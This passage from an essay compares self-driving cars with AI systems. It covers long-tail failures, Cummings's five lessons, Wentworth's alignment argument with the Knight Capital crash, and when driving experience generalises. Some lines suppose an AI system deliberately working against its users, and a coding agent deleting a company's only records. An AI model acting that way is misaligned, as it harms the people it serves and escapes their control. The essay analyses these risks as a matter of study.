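Driving also gives engineers unusually good opportunities to learn. The cars repeat the same basic actions millions of times, and a collision is obvious within seconds. Companies can start with a safety driver in one neighbourhood, expand slowly, and withdraw when something goes wrong. None of this helps much with an irreversible action that nobody has tried before.

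The comparison with driving is even weaker for systems that people try to attack. Most people on the road are trying to avoid a crash, although robotaxis meet occasional hostility, such as an SUV driver who cut off a Waymo and then backed into it twice. In Koopman's long-list example, about 99,000 very rare kinds of failure remain after a billion miles. An attacker who discovers one of them can cause it every day. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform when someone has a reason to attack it.

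### Cummings's five lessons

Missy Cummings, who had been a senior safety adviser at NHTSA, drew a more pessimistic lesson in 2023. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings argues that driving systems and large language models share a weakness because both make statistical guesses without understanding the situation. The article draws five lessons from self-driving cars:

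1. Automation moves human error from the driver's seat to the writing of the software, where it can stay hidden.
2. Failures are hard to predict. One example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason.
3. Statistical estimates are a poor substitute for judgement when information is missing. In June 2022, a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and the other car hit it.
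4. Models need constant maintenance as the world changes. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses may no longer recognise them reliably.
5. Failures can spread beyond one vehicle, as when about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and caused a traffic jam.

Cummings concludes that governments need more technical expertise and should set limits on where AI systems operate, but opposes a ban or a pause.

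Waymo's later record is the best answer to Cummings. Its cars still make statistical predictions, yet they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If language models resemble driving systems as closely as Cummings says, this success is evidence about language models too. Cummings also wrote that self-driving cars have rear-end collisions at about twice the human rate. That doesn't fit Waymo's later results, in which rear-end crashes causing injury occurred at about half the human benchmark rate.

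But a good average doesn't refute most of the five lessons. The school-bus failure came from a change to the software, which fits the first lesson. The stoppages during the San Francisco power cut and in Wuhan were much larger versions of the Cruise traffic jam. Cummings's practical case for outside oversight is therefore stronger than the claim that statistical systems can't cope with uncertainty.

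### Wentworth's argument about advanced AI

John Wentworth uses self-driving cars to argue that fixing AI's problems one by one won't be enough if much of its risk lies in the long tail. In the discussion under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth adds the case of Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. In August 2012, someone accidentally connected the real market to a testing program that generated random orders. Staff fixed the error about 45 minutes later, but it had already ruined the company. Ordinary tests would have missed the mistake because it lay outside the part of the system they covered.

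Waymo's record is a partial answer, since its cars became safer than human drivers while new kinds of failure kept appearing. This fits one reader's objection that a product needs only an acceptable failure rate. That reasoning works when each failure does limited damage, but not in a case like Knight Capital, where a single failure ruined the company.

The same reader also argued that random mistakes are unlikely to cause a human catastrophe, so the main danger of one comes from an AI system that competently works against people. The reader reasoned that such a system would have to generalise very well, so it would also handle rare situations well.

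Wentworth replied that a system could predict the world perfectly and still not do what people want, because its designers have to translate their wishes into instructions, and that translation can fail in many rare cases. Wentworth nevertheless gave at least a 20% chance that advanced AI would turn out aligned with human wishes by default.

Waymo's recalls give this reply some support, because in some of them the car detected what mattered but prioritised the wrong thing. It recognised floodwater and drove in slowly, or saw a school bus and tried to get out of its way. Better perception would not have fixed either choice. But these were ordinary mistakes with limited consequences, and they are almost no evidence of whether an AI system would deliberately work against its users.

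### When is driving a good guide?

The more a task resembles driving in these respects, the more relevant Waymo's experience becomes:

| Feature | In driving | Driving is a poor guide when |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Cars repeat similar actions over millions of miles | Each important action is new |
| Feedback | Most harm is obvious within seconds | Harm takes years to appear, or nobody notices it |
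| Scale of harm | One crash usually affects a few people | One failure can affect thousands |
| Release | Companies expand gradually and can withdraw | The system reaches everyone at once, or its actions are irreversible |
| Opponents | Few people try to cause a crash | Someone gains from making the system fail |
| Fallback | Slowing or stopping is usually safe | Every option is risky, including doing nothing |

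A single AI product can make both recoverable and irreversible mistakes. A coding agent that fixes small bugs in a test environment gets quick feedback and can try again. The same agent may be able to delete a company's only copy of its records, and thousands of successful bug fixes would be little evidence that it won't.

Even the repetitive work may keep producing new kinds of failure, since these were still fairly likely late in Li and colleagues' trial with coding agents.
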